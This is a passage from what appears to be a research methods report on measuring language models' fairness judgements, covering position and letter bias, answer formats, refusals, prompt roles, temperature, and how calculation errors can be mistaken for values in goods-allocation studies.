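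The average effects also hide a simple rule in the "fairest" answers. The model calls equal pay fairest unless Lio makes more nets and Tam has no greater need. Let *S* be 1 when Lio makes more nets and 0 otherwise, and let *N* be 1 when Tam needs more and 0 otherwise. The answers fit the formula 1 − *S* + *S* × *N*, where 1 means equal pay and 0 means unequal pay. Tam's need changes the answer only when Lio makes more nets, so an analysis without the *S* × *N* term would miss the rule.

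Even at 50 shells each, equal pay gives the worse-off person more than the 40 they would get under the unequal rule, so maximin favours equal pay in all 16 vignettes. The researcher can add a third level of output, at which equal pay gives each person only 35 shells, to test whether a model's support for equal pay depends on the worst-off person gaining from it.

Respondents may guess at facts a vignette leaves out, so a vignette can only separate the effects of the facts it states. Nettle and Saxe (2020), in *Preferences for redistribution are sensitive to perceived luck, social homogeneity, war and scarcity*, asked people how much redistribution would be appropriate in hypothetical villages. The answers depended on the role of luck, how alike the villagers were, whether there was a war and whether resources were scarce. A researcher who isn't studying those conditions should state them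 in the vignette and hold them constant.

### Checking that the model accepted the facts

A model can repeat the assumption that equal pay has no effect on output and still reason as if it did. The researcher should therefore test separately whether the model recalls the assumption and whether it accepts it, preferably in copies of the conversation so that the checks can't influence its answer about fairness.

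- Ask for a stated fact: "How many shells does Tam get under equal pay?"
- Ask for a consequence that the vignette does not state: "The workshop made 120 nets last month. How many will it make next month if the islanders adopt equal pay?" In the version with no effect on output, the answer should be 120.
- Ask about the future: "What will Tam's pay be in three years if the islanders adopt equal pay now?" The answer should be 60 or 50 shells if the rule lasts, and 40 if it doesn't.
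- Ask the model to explain its choice, and look for facts that contradict the vignette. An explanation that mentions lost effort in the version without any is a warning sign, but a clean explanation doesn't prove that the model accepted the facts.
- Include a few vignettes in which equal pay increases output. A model that still objects that equal pay will reduce effort is probably ignoring the stated facts.

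Researchers should report results both with and without the vignettes that failed a check. Dropping those vignettes can distort the comparison, because a model is likely to fail most often where the stated facts are least like the real world. If one version of a fact causes most of the failures, it is better to rewrite that version.

### Invented groups and reversed status

Real group names can introduce factual beliefs that the researcher did not intend. Given a case about a poor minority, a model may attribute the poverty to discrimination, and it may have learned what people usually say about such cases. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) proposes using invented groups, such as the Orins, Belans and Taves, and specifying each group's size, income, health and opportunities. If a model's decision changes only when familiar labels replace the invented ones, the model is responding to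 the labels rather than the stated facts.

Neuman also proposes reversing the usual status of groups. Suppose the Orins dominated an island for centuries but are now its poorest group, while the once-marginalised Taves control most of the land. The islanders can give a grant to only one of the two groups. Maximin favours the Orins, but a model that has learned to side with historically marginalised groups might choose the Taves.

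Neuman presents both tests as part of a research programme, so how models would do on them is still unknown. The reversal also has a weakness as a test of memorised scripts, because a respondent might favour the Taves on principle, believing that past wrongs create a debt that later wealth doesn't cancel. The researcher can separate the two explanations by adding that the Orins have already paid full compensation. This gives someone concerned with repairing past wrongs much less reason to favour the Taves, but leaves the familiar storyline in place.

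Job titles can cause the same trouble as group names. In the original question, the researcher could call the surgeons "velders" and the cleaners "morrans", and describe each job's training, hours, output and effect on other people's lives. If a model pays velders and morrans the same but surgeons more than cleaners on identical facts, the titles have influenced its answer. The researcher could then check the model's forecasts, such as how many surgeons would quit, to see whether the titles changed what it expected people to do.

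## Answer formats, wording and the role given to the model

A model given the same facts about Lio and Tam can answer differently depending on whether equal pay is the first or second option, or whether the question asks for a rating or a choice. To measure the effect of such a difference, a researcher has to change only that feature and ask again.

### Option order and labels

Suppose a researcher asks a model 200 times whether it is fairer to give two people $50 each or to give one $80 and the other $40. Half of the prompts list the equal division first, and the other half list it second. In both halves, the model picks the option listed first 70% of the time.

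| Order in the prompt | Chose 50 and 50 | Chose 80 and 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 first | 70 | 30 |
| 80 and 40 first | 30 | 70 |
| Both orders together | 100 | 100 |

If a model always chooses the option in the same position, averaging its answers over the two orders gives 50% for each division. This result is not evidence of balanced values, because the answers show only a preference for a position.

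Let *p* be the share of equal choices when the equal division comes first, and *q* the share when it comes second. The average, (*p* + *q*)/2, estimates how far the model leans towards equality, and (*p* − *q*)/2 estimates the effect of listing an option first. Here *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.3, so the estimates are 0.5 and 0.2, and the model shows no overall lean. A model with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5 has the same order effect but leans towards equality, because it chooses the equal division 70% of the time overall. Researchers should report both estimates for every question.

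A model that averages 0.5 but strongly favors one position may rate the two divisions as equally fair and use position to break the tie, or it may be ignoring the amounts. A choice between $60 each and $50 each helps distinguish these explanations, since a model that still picks the first option 70% of the time is not using the amounts. Some principles also produce real ties. If a model ranks divisions only by their total, $50 each ties with $70 and $30, so position may determine that answer even if it doesn't determine the model's other answers.

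Pooling answers across many questions can hide the effect of option order. If a model answered "A" in both orders on half of the questions and "B" in both orders on the rest, it would choose each letter equally often, even though none of its answers depended on the content. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) therefore separates a preference for a letter, which shows up in pooled answers, from sensitivity to order, which shows up only question by question. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models answered 2,182 dilemmas with ten options each and favoured the first position only slightly. That result is based on pooled answers, so many individual answers could still have depended on order.

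Swapping the order also can't show whether a model favours the first position or the letter A. For that, the researcher needs four versions of each question, with each division in each position and under each letter.

The best-known demonstration of these biases, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024), used models that are now old. It put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau survey, to 43 models, including versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3, and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter. All the models were substantially biased towards answers labelled A, even when A was not listed first. In the paper's illustration, a model was asked whether a person had given birth in the past year. It gave "A" a probability of 0.82 when A meant yes and 0.80 when A meant no.

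Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged over all possible orders of the answer options, or a large sample of them. Models trained only to predict text gave nearly equal probability to every answer, whatever the question. Models with further training to follow instructions varied more, but their answers still resembled random choices more than the American population's answers. Even for GPT-4, the model closest to the census, only 6 of the 25 answers were nearer to the census figures than to an even spread.

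A model that answers at random will seem to agree most with whichever group of people is most evenly divided. For example, random choices among Yaari and Bar-Hillel's five divisions of fruit would overlap by 73% with the answers of people who read the tastes version, but by only 38% with the answers of people who read the needs version, because nearly everyone in the needs version chose the same division. A researcher could easily mistake this difference for a finding about the model's view of fairness.

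Newer models can also choose the same letter regardless of which option it stands for. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas 40 times each, swapping the order of the two options in half of the runs. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times in each order, so it chose each option exactly 50% of the time overall. Won and colleagues compare this to a student who always marks the same letter without reading the question, and who appears perfectly balanced because the examiner swaps the options.

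The decisiveness score was the average of 2 × |*P* − 0.5|, where *P* is the share of answers favouring one side of a dilemma. A model that always takes the same side scores 1, and a model at 50% everywhere scores 0. A low score can reflect mild views, but it can also result from choosing the same letter when the options are swapped, since the model then favours each side half the time. Opus scored 0.34 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0.06. Opus gave mostly the same letter in both orders on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, and DeepSeek did so on all 18. On the seven dilemmas where its letter followed the content, Opus scored 0.62.

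An indifferent model would also sometimes favour the same letter in both orders. With 20 answers in each order, it has an 82% chance of favouring one letter in a given order instead of splitting 10–10. When it favours a letter in both orders, the two letters match half the time. Chance would therefore produce a match on about 34% of the dilemmas (0.82² ÷ 2). Claude Sonnet 5 matched on 9 of 18 dilemmas, which is too close to 34% to rule out indifference. The counts for Opus and DeepSeek are harder to explain by chance.

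### Ratings and choices

With rating items, the main danger is that the model agrees with everything. Researchers can check for this by including opposite statements, such as "Equal pay is fair even when one person works harder" and "Equal pay is unfair when one person works harder." *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires. People who agreed with statements worded in one direction tended to disagree with those worded in the other (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82), while models that agreed with one tended to agree with the other too (+0.61 to +0.81). Because of this risk, *Framing the Narrative* (2026) collected open-text answers alongside its agree–disagree scale.

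A mean rating of 3 on a five-point scale may come from thirty 3s, or from fifteen 1s and fifteen 5s, so researchers should publish the whole distribution.

Forced choices prevent a model from agreeing with both sides, and researchers can match the options for social desirability, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) does. But a single choice doesn't show how strong the preference is. The simplest check is to ask the same question as a forced choice and as a rating, and sometimes the results agree. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios, first choosing among three ways of handling an emotion and then rating all three, and the main patterns were largely the same.

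In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) found much less agreement between question formats. He asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown or repetitive work, using five formats. Two were forms of forced choice, two asked at what point the model would stop accepting a downside, and one asked for an exchange rate between outcomes. Averaged across models, the ranking of outcomes from forced choices had almost no correlation with one of the stopping-point formats (0.01) and a negative correlation with the other (−0.29).

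Hung then estimated how well a model's profile of preferences would hold up if someone repeated the study with new formats. With *f* formats and *r* repetitions of each question, the estimate is

*G* = *M* / (*M* + *F*/*f* + *R*/(*f* × *r*)).

*M* is the variation between models that stays the same across formats, *F* is the variation that depends on the combination of model and format, and *R* is the variation between repetitions. His estimates were 0.028, 0.196 and 0.328, so 88% of the variation between models depended on the format. Five formats with five repetitions of each give a *G* of 0.35, where 1 would be perfect. Doubling the number of repetitions raises it only to 0.38, while doubling the number of formats raises it to 0.52.

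These figures come from only five models, because the other three gave usable answers to too few questions. Questions about a model's own treatment may also be unusually sensitive to format. Human oversight was the only outcome on which the differences between models stayed much the same across formats. Sensitivity to format therefore varies a lot by topic, and fairness questions may be less affected than the average. Still, a researcher who can afford more prompts should probably add a second format before a hundredth repetition.

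### Forcing an answer or accepting "it depends"

Mahajan and colleagues found that the models they tested often answered "equal" or "it depends" when allowed to. They also tested whether a model's stated ranking of 16 abstract values better predicts its choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas when these replies are offered. They ranked the values by how often the model favored each one, ignoring neutral answers, and correlated the stated ranking with the one from the dilemmas.

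| Abstract comparisons | Concrete dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Much higher for most models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 under the first protocol to about 0.7 under the second. This is probably because forced answers to abstract questions mix real priorities with arbitrary picks, and a neutral option removes many of the arbitrary ones.

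The collapse under the third protocol does not show that the models had no priorities, because some of them gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma and their rankings depended on the few other answers. The abstract comparisons can also leave few answers to rank from. Sixteen values make 240 ordered pairs, and five wordings of each make 1,200 questions. If a model takes a side in only 5% of them, each value's rank depends on seven or eight answers on average.

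There is a good argument for forcing an answer. A hospital with one free bed has to give it to someone, and a model that replies "it depends" to every hard case doesn't show users what it would recommend. Results from the second protocol also suggest that forced answers can be informative, since the models' forced choices still followed the priorities they had offered freely.

"It depends" is often the right answer to a fairness question. Someone who believes in desert can't say whether $50 each is fair without knowing who did the work, and forcing a choice would record a principle they don't hold. The answer is much less reasonable when the vignette has already stated each person's work and needs. "Equally fair" is a different answer, because a principle can imply it. A maximin respondent would give it when comparing $50 each with $70 and $50, since the lowest amount is $50 in both. Merging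 it with "it depends" would lose evidence for maximin.

It therefore makes sense to offer both replies first and, when a model answers "it depends", to ask what the answer depends on. If the reply is "on who worked more", the researcher can add that fact and ask again. The researcher can then ask the original question in a separate conversation and require a choice. The report should give the share of neutral answers next to the forced-choice result, so that readers can distinguish a model that chose equality in 80 of 100 cases without being forced from one that did so in five and chose it in 75 more only when forced.

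The position of a neutral option can also affect a model's answers, and Mahajan and colleagues always listed their neutral options third and fourth. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) moved an "unknown" option through all three places on a test of social bias. The model chose it 92.6% of the time when it came first and about 95% of the time when it came second or third. The overall difference is small, but on 7.8% of the questions, position alone determined whether the model answered or abstained.

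### Refusals

A refusal differs from "it depends" because the model declines the task. Researchers often delete refusals and calculate percentages from the remaining answers, which is harmless only if the model would have answered the refused questions the same way as the others. Suppose a model answers all 50 questions about money and picks the equal division in 40 of them. It refuses 40 of 50 medical questions and picks the equal division in 2 of the remaining 10. The pooled result is 42 out of 60, or 70%, although the model chose the equal division in 80% of the money questions and only 20% of the medical questions it answered.

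The researcher should report refusals separately for each type of question and calculate the overall share at both extremes. In this example, it would be 82% if every refusal had been a vote for equality and 42% if none had been. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that deleting refusals also hides whether a model refuses more often when a question mentions one group than another, and that difference may be the most important finding.

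Refusal rates also depend on the question format and the system prompt. In Hung's study, 92% of answers were usable when a question described the size of a cost in words, compared with 72% when it asked for an exchange rate. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18% of his questions overall and was one of the three models he had to leave out. Won and colleagues found that the same model, accessed directly through its developer's programming interface, refused about 10% of their one-letter questions, sometimes objecting that one letter would distort a judgement that depended on the situation. When they added a general system prompt of the kind developers write for AI agents (standing instructions that come before the question), it refused none of 720 questions.

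Software that searches replies for an answer can mistake a refusal for one. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), GPT-5 sometimes declined to rate how a particular society sees a behaviour and gave a general estimate instead. The study rightly excluded those estimates because they were answers to a different question. Software can also mistake an answer for a refusal. *Refusal Is Not Scored* checked 67 replies that its software had classed as refusals and found that four were real answers containing a refusal phrase. Reading a sample of replies by hand catches both kinds of error.

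### "Is your share acceptable?" and "Would you like to swap?"

Two wordings can seem to ask about the same thing but set different tasks. Han and colleagues tested this with data from 150 people, each of whom had judged ten divisions of pirate treasure in one of five treatments.

| Treatment | Bundles shown | Values shown | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own bundle only | Own | Is your share acceptable? |
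| 2 | Everyone's | Own | Is your share acceptable? |
| 3 | Everyone's | Own | Keep or swap? |
| 4 | Everyone's | Own and others' | Is your share acceptable? |
| 5 | Everyone's | Own and others' | Keep or swap? |

Han and colleagues created a simulated participant for each person by giving the model the same ten questions in the same order in a single conversation. Each model gave 1,500 answers, except GPT-5.6-Terra, which left two blank, and every answer had a human counterpart. In the swap treatments, they counted a decision to keep the bundle as a judgement that it was fair.

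| Respondent | Matched the individual person | Matched the most common human answer | Called its share acceptable | Kept its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4-14B | 67% | 82% | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 63% | 82% | 58% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 73% | 43% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 61% | 68% | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 69% | 28% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 68% | 42% | 28% |
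| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 60% | 25% | 46% |

The last two columns cover only the treatments that showed everyone's bundles. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model, matched people less often than the much smaller Phi-4-14B did. No model could have matched every individual, because people disagreed. If three out of four people accept a share, a model that always accepts it will match 75% of them.

Agreement rates also hide large differences in how often people and models accept a bundle. Some bundles were worth less than a quarter of the treasure but still met a standard called the maximin share, which is the most a person could guarantee themselves if they split the treasure into four bundles and received the worst one. People accepted 46% of these bundles and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted fewer than 1%, yet a model that rejected all of them would agree with people 54% of the time. When Han and colleagues trained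 Phi-4-14B on some of the human answers, its agreement on the acceptability questions rose because it had started to say yes to everything.

The choice of question would also have changed the study's conclusion. On the acceptability question, GPT-5.6-Terra looks far stricter than people, with an acceptance rate of 30% against their 73%. On the swap question, the two are close, at 26% for the model and 31% for people. People's answers to the two questions don't necessarily conflict, since someone can think a share is fair and still want a better one. The swap question therefore measures something closer to self-interest, and researchers shouldn't treat keeping a share and accepting it as the same judgement.

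DeepSeek-R1 moved in the opposite direction from people. In the fifth treatment, it made 35% of the available swaps that would have benefited it at another pirate's expense, while people made 72% and GPT-5.6-Terra 99%. The score does not distinguish a model that turns down such a swap out of concern for the other pirate from one that is satisfied with its own bundle.

The models' written reasons also changed with the question. Three models reasoned mainly about proportionality when they saw only their own share, and mainly about their own gain when asked whether to swap. When they saw every bundle but were still asked about acceptability, proportionality was the most common standard, but made up only 28 to 47% of the reasons. Once they also saw how the others valued the bundles, they mostly checked for envy (56 to 95%). When an allocation was in fact envy-free, however, the models cited the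 absence of envy whatever the question. Asking a model to explain its answer will not reveal one underlying principle if the question already suggests a principle.

Smaller changes in wording also affected the answers. Models approved fewer shares when "fair" replaced "acceptable", and fewer still when the question was about the whole "allocation" instead of "your share", although the most advanced models' answers shifted less when "fair" was the only change. These wordings are not true paraphrases, since a person can accept an unfair share. A paraphrase test should keep the key word and change the rest. The researcher should report the range of results across wordings as well as the average.

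### One question or many in a conversation

Han and colleagues left each model's earlier answers in the conversation, to match what people had experienced. Earlier answers can influence later ones, for example by leading a model to stay consistent with its first reply. They also estimated how much of the variation in answers was due to differences between participants. For people, this share was between 3% and 29%, depending on the treatment, as expected given their different views. But all the simulated participants for a given model are the same model, so any lasting differences between them probably come from the conversation. The share was close to zero for most models, but for DeepSeek-70B it was 56% in the second treatment and 62% in the fourth.

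Researchers can test directly whether earlier questions affect later answers by asking each question both in a new conversation and in a series, with the order shuffled. If the answers differ, those from separate conversations are easier to interpret. Answers from the series may still be informative if real users would ask several such questions in a row.

### The role given to the model

A prompt can make the model a recipient, a judge, an adviser or an official with a budget. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 224 short cases about cultural values, such as autonomy versus obedience. Overall, the models favoured the more secular or self-directed option in 57% of answers when acting as an agent, 62% when choosing on someone's behalf, 67% when giving advice and 80% when judging someone else's behaviour.

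Roles may not explain all of that difference, because each role had its own set of cases. The options also always appeared in the same order, and the secular or self-directed one came second in most of the cases where Didenko and colleagues could classify the options automatically. A model that tended to pick the second option would have looked more secular and self-directed than it was. To isolate the effect of the role, a fairness questionnaire should use the same division in every role and present the options in both orders. For instance, the model could judge Ana and Ben's employer for paying them equally, advise the employer on what to pay them, or set the pay itself.

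Personality instructions can have a larger effect. Han and colleagues found that when Phi-4-14B could see only its own bundle, telling it that it was a selfish person who cared only about its own wellbeing cut its acceptance of proportional shares from 100% to 3%. Told to be generous, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 37% of bundles worth at least half the treasure, down from 100%. The effects differed between models. Told to be selfish, DeepSeek-70B accepted all the bundles worth at least half the treasure, up from 57%, but its acceptance of smaller bundles that only met the maximin share fell from 92% to 68%. A researcher who wants the model's default answers should first ask without such instructions, then add a few to see how easily the answers change.

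### Visible reasoning and temperature

In Won and colleagues' study, letting models write out their reasoning before answering greatly reduced the tendency to repeat a letter. DeepSeek-V4-Flash repeated its letter on all 18 dilemmas without reasoning and on 22% of them with it, and its decisiveness score rose from 0.06 to 0.63. For Claude Opus 4.8, most of the rise in decisiveness came earlier, when the researchers switched from the developer's command-line program to its programming interface, with reasoning still off. Won and colleagues claim only that the repeated letters didn't reflect values, not that the answers with reasoning are the true ones.

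A model may not reason even when reasoning is turned on. At the highest setting, Opus reasoned before only 18% of its one-letter answers in Korean, and Sonnet 5 before 83%. In a later test, Opus reasoned before 21% of its answers in Korean and 78% in English. Researchers should record whether each answer came with reasoning and compare answers with and without it on the same questions.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. If the model answers with a single letter and no reasoning, a letter with probability *p* at temperature 1 has a probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*) at temperature *T*. With two options, a model that picks the equal division 60% of the time at temperature 1 picks it about 69% of the time at 0.5 and almost always near 0. At temperature 0, a slight preference therefore looks the same as a strong one. Running the questions at the default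 temperature as well shows the difference. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) asked each question 30 times at temperature 1. For the seven models whose probabilities are available, the average answers almost perfectly matched the exact expected values calculated from those probabilities.

Repeating a question at temperature 0 adds little information. Didenko and colleagues asked most of their models each question 30 times at that setting, which gave 6,750 answers per model, but the answers to a given question were nearly always identical. Together they carried about as much information as 225 independent answers, so treating all 6,750 as independent would make the margin of error about 5.5 times too small. Researchers should average the repetitions first and count each question once.

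## Telling a value from a calculation error

A model that favours equality can still return an unequal division because it got the sums wrong. Suppose Ana and Ben inherit a painting, a clock and $50 in cash, and each values the painting at $60 and the clock at $40. A model writes that it will treat them equally, but gives Ana the painting and $25, and Ben the clock and $25. Ana's share is then worth $85 and Ben's is worth $65. To make the shares equal, the model should have given Ana $15 of the cash and Ben $35, making each share worth $75.

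Hosseini and Khanna set this problem with unnamed goods, and three of their four models split the money evenly. Those models may have left the goods out of the totals by mistake, or they may have treated equality as equal cash. A researcher can check by asking what each person has altogether. If the model answers 85 and 65 and keeps its division, its standard was probably equal cash. If it changes the division, the first one was probably a mistake. But some models change any answer that a user questions, so the researcher should question some correct divisions as well.

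### One equal division among 81

Hosseini and Khanna took ten problems from Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe's 2007 questionnaire study of people. They gave each problem 100 times to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. In the prompt, they asked for the fairest allocation and stated that there were no correct or incorrect answers. In Problem 6, three people value four goods as follows.

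| | Good A | Good B | Good C | Good D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 48 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| Person 2 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 1 | 45 | 52 |

People most often proposed these four divisions.

| Goods for persons 1, 2 and 3 | Value to each | Criterion satisfied | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| D; A and B; C | 45, 45, 45 | Equality | 32.6% |
| A; B and C; D | 48, 60, 52 | Envy-free, maximin, Pareto efficient | 28.1% |
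| A; C; D (B thrown away) | 48, 40, 52 | Envy-free | 18.4% |
| A; B; C and D | 48, 20, 97 | Greatest total | 7.9% |

GPT-4o's one equal division was the only one that any of the four models proposed. Only one of the 81 ways to hand out all four goods is equal, so handing them out at random would produce an equal division about as often as GPT-4o did.

The menu on which GPT-4o usually chose equality listed these same four divisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also chose the equal one more than 80% of the time, when random choice would have produced 25%. The equal division gives each person 45, but another option on the menu gives them 48, 60 and 52, which is better for all three. The menu listed the goods each person would get but not their values, so a model could have chosen the equal division without calculating that the other was better for everyone. These choices therefore may not show that both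 models valued equality all along and just couldn't find the equal division.

### Handing out goods one at a time

Hosseini and Khanna give an example of how the item-by-item method described earlier can miss equality. In it, GPT-4o works on Problem 2, which has these values.

| | Good A | Good B | Good C | Good D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 47 | 45 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 45 | 5 | 48 | 2 |
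| Person 3 | 23 | 25 | 32 | 20 |

GPT-4o wrote that it would follow maximin. It gave B to Person 1, who valued it at 47, and C to Person 2, who valued it at 48. It then gave D to Person 3, writing that Person 3 valued D most, although A was still available and worth more to Person 3. That left A, which was to go to whoever had least. GPT-4o identified this as Person 1, who had 47, although Person 3 had 20. The final values were 52, 48 and 20.

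A reader who saw only that result would conclude that GPT-4o tolerates large gaps. Without the slips, Person 3 would have received both A and D, and the values would have been 47, 48 and 43. Another division gives everyone at least 45, so GPT-4o's method was also at fault: even without slips, it falls short of the principle GPT-4o had stated.

In Problem 2, the equal division gives C to Person 1, A to Person 2, and B and D to Person 3, so that each has 45. Nobody gets their favourite good in this division or in the equal division in Problem 6. A procedure that begins by giving people their favourites therefore can't reach either division, even if the model adds correctly.

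### Whether the models could equalise on request

The natural check is to tell a model to produce an equal division and see whether it can. Hosseini and Khanna did this by replacing the request for the fairest allocation with an instruction to make everyone value their own bundle equally. In other runs, they told the models to maximise the total value. The table gives the number of successes in 100 attempts. Problem 0 is the example with two people and three goods from the first section of this report, and Problem 7 has three people, three goods and five units of money.

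| Model | Told to equalise: Problems 0, 2, 7 | Told to maximise the total: Problems 0, 2, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16, 13, 37 | 88, 39, 37 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12, 6, 2 | 100, 96, 98 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1, 2, 1 | 99, 96, 34 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1, 0, 7 | 99, 77, 16 |

These models found the allocation with the greatest total value far more easily than an equal one, at least in the problems without money. Maximizing the total requires no search, since each good goes to whoever values it most. Free answers from such models will therefore lean towards the greatest total whatever the models' values are, and a researcher who treats that lean as a preference is mostly measuring which criterion is easier to compute.

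The same figures can show whether lack of skill explains the whole gap between generated and selected answers. If a model aims for equality in a share *v* of its attempts and succeeds with probability *c* when it does, it should produce the equal division in roughly *v* × *c* of its free answers. In Problem 7, GPT-4o chose the equal division from a menu more than 60% of the time and found it in 37% of attempts when told to. If it aimed for equality as often in its free answers as it chose it from the menu, it should have produced the equal division in at least 22% of them. It did so in 8%. The direct instruction may have made it search harder, in which case 22% is too high. Otherwise, GPT-4o aimed for equality less often when it had to write its own answer than when it could choose equality from a menu.

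A second experiment also suggests that skill was only part of the explanation. Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a worked example that listed several possible allocations and explained which criteria each one met. GPT-4o then produced the equal division in 28% of attempts at Problem 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 44%, both significant increases. Problem 6 has the same number of people and goods and looks about equally hard, but there the rates were only 3% and 0%. The equal division satisfies maximin in Problem 2, whereas in Problem 6 another allocation would make everyone better off. The worked example may have led the models to avoid an equal division that was worse for everyone.

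Their menu choices changed in a similar way when Hosseini and Khanna added each person's value and an explanation of the criteria to every option. In three of the five menu problems, equality and maximin pointed to different options. GPT-4o's most common choice in all three had been equality, but with the added text it switched to maximin in two of them. But the added text also named the principles, and Llama 3 70B, given the same kind of text, switched to equality in four of the five problems. Hosseini and Khanna suspect that words such as "maximin" and "equitable" made the models more likely to choose those options. To test the effect of the values alone, a researcher would have to show them without the names.

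### Models that passed over equality on the menu

The menu made no such difference for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, which chose the equal division less than 2% and less than 1% of the time, respectively. Gemini most often chose the greatest total in all five problems. An inability to find the equal division can't explain these results, since the menu listed it.

Hosseini and Khanna also offered a menu for Problem 2 on which every option was unequal. Gemini chose values of 92, 45 and 20 in 93% of attempts, and Llama did so in 73%. This option had the widest gap but also by far the greatest total, so choosing it is consistent with a concern for the total and isn't evidence of a preference for inequality. GPT-4o chose 45, 45 and 25 over 48, 45 and 25 in 89% of attempts. These two options differ only in that good D is thrown away in the first and given to Person 1 in the second. Taken at face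 value, GPT-4o was willing to destroy something useful to keep the gap three points smaller. But the paper numbers the options from the smallest gap to the widest. If the models saw them in that order, a habit of choosing the first or last option could have contributed to both results.

### Total welfare and envy in larger problems

In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on tens of thousands of randomly generated problems, typically with five people and 15 goods. They also used 4,835 real problems from Spliddit.org, a website that helps people divide things. The standard prompt told the model to allocate the goods "fairly" and to return only a list matching each good to a person, without any reasoning.

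Each answer received two scores, one for total welfare, as a percentage of the highest possible total, and one for envy. The envy score leaves one good out of each comparison, because complete envy-freeness is often impossible when goods can't be split. For each pair of people, it divides the value person *i* puts on their own bundle by the value *i* puts on person *j*'s bundle without the good *i* wants most. The score is the lowest of these ratios, capped at 100%.

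As an illustration, suppose Ana and Ben share four identical goods, each worth 12 to Ana and 8 to Ben.

| Ana gets | Ben gets | Total | Total score | Envy score | Product of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 48 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 44 | 92% | 50% | 288 |
| 2 | 2 | 40 | 83% | 100% | 384 |

If Ana gets three goods and Ben gets one, Ben's share is worth 8 to him. Ana's bundle is worth 16 to him once he ignores one good, so the score is 8/16, or 50%. The last column illustrates the Nash-welfare algorithm, which Cookson and colleagues used as their main benchmark. It picks the division with the highest product of values and always scores 100% on this measure of envy.

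| | Total score | Envy score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Nash-welfare algorithm | 86% | 100% |

The two scores are on different scales. In the example with Ana and Ben, moving one good lowers the total score by 8 or 9 points and raises the envy score by 50. The table therefore doesn't show that models give almost three times as much weight to the total as to envy.

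Cookson and colleagues conclude that models told to be fair tend to put collective welfare ahead of an even distribution. They point out that as some people came to value everything more highly than others did, the models' envy scores fell quickly while their total scores stayed high. But a model would produce the same pattern if it gave each good to whoever valued it most, without applying any standard of fairness. Following that rule takes one comparison of five numbers per good, whereas avoiding envy requires keeping track of five growing bundles.

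The answer format may have encouraged the simpler method. When Hosseini and Khanna required a list of goods and recipients straight away, instead of extracting it from a free answer with a second prompt, the most common answer changed in three of ten problems for GPT-4o and in seven for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Several models also became more likely to give each good to the person who valued it most. Cookson and colleagues used almost the same format for every question, but they did find that Claude and Gemini achieved higher totals when each line of the prompt showed everyone's value for one good, which makes the highest value easy to spot. They reasonably ask whether a model misses the greatest total out of concern for fairness or because it couldn't find it.

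In *Don't Try This at Home*, an earlier version of the study with different random data, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah attributed similar results mainly to a lack of ability. One of their comparisons supports that reading. On the random data, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse on both envy and the total than round robin, a method in which people take turns picking their favourite remaining good. A strong preference for a high total can explain extra envy, but not extra envy together with a lower total.

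The best evidence that wording also mattered comes from the published version, which used two prompts to request low envy. One defined the criterion and called it a fairness criterion. The other presented it as a pure mathematics problem, without mentioning fairness or the allocation of goods. With the first prompt, all three models scored better on envy than when told only to be fair, but their scores still fell as the total and low envy came into sharper conflict. With the second, the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini no longer fell, but Claude still favoured the total.

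GPT-4o and Gemini did worse when the prompt mentioned fairness, even though both prompts asked for the same calculation, so they were evidently capable of doing better. Cookson and colleagues think that the word "fair" leads a model to mix the stated criterion with its own ideas about fairness. But a mathematical prompt may simply make a model calculate more carefully, in which case the difference is weak evidence about its values. The models' envy scores also declined under all the prompts as the number of people grew, probably because the problems became too hard.

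### Scoring competence and reliability alongside the choice

Fish and colleagues built a check on skill into the simulated company described earlier. They plot each run as a point, *P*, with revenue on one axis and the pay gap on the other. If *E* is the most equal schedule and *R* the one with the highest revenue, the score for the run is

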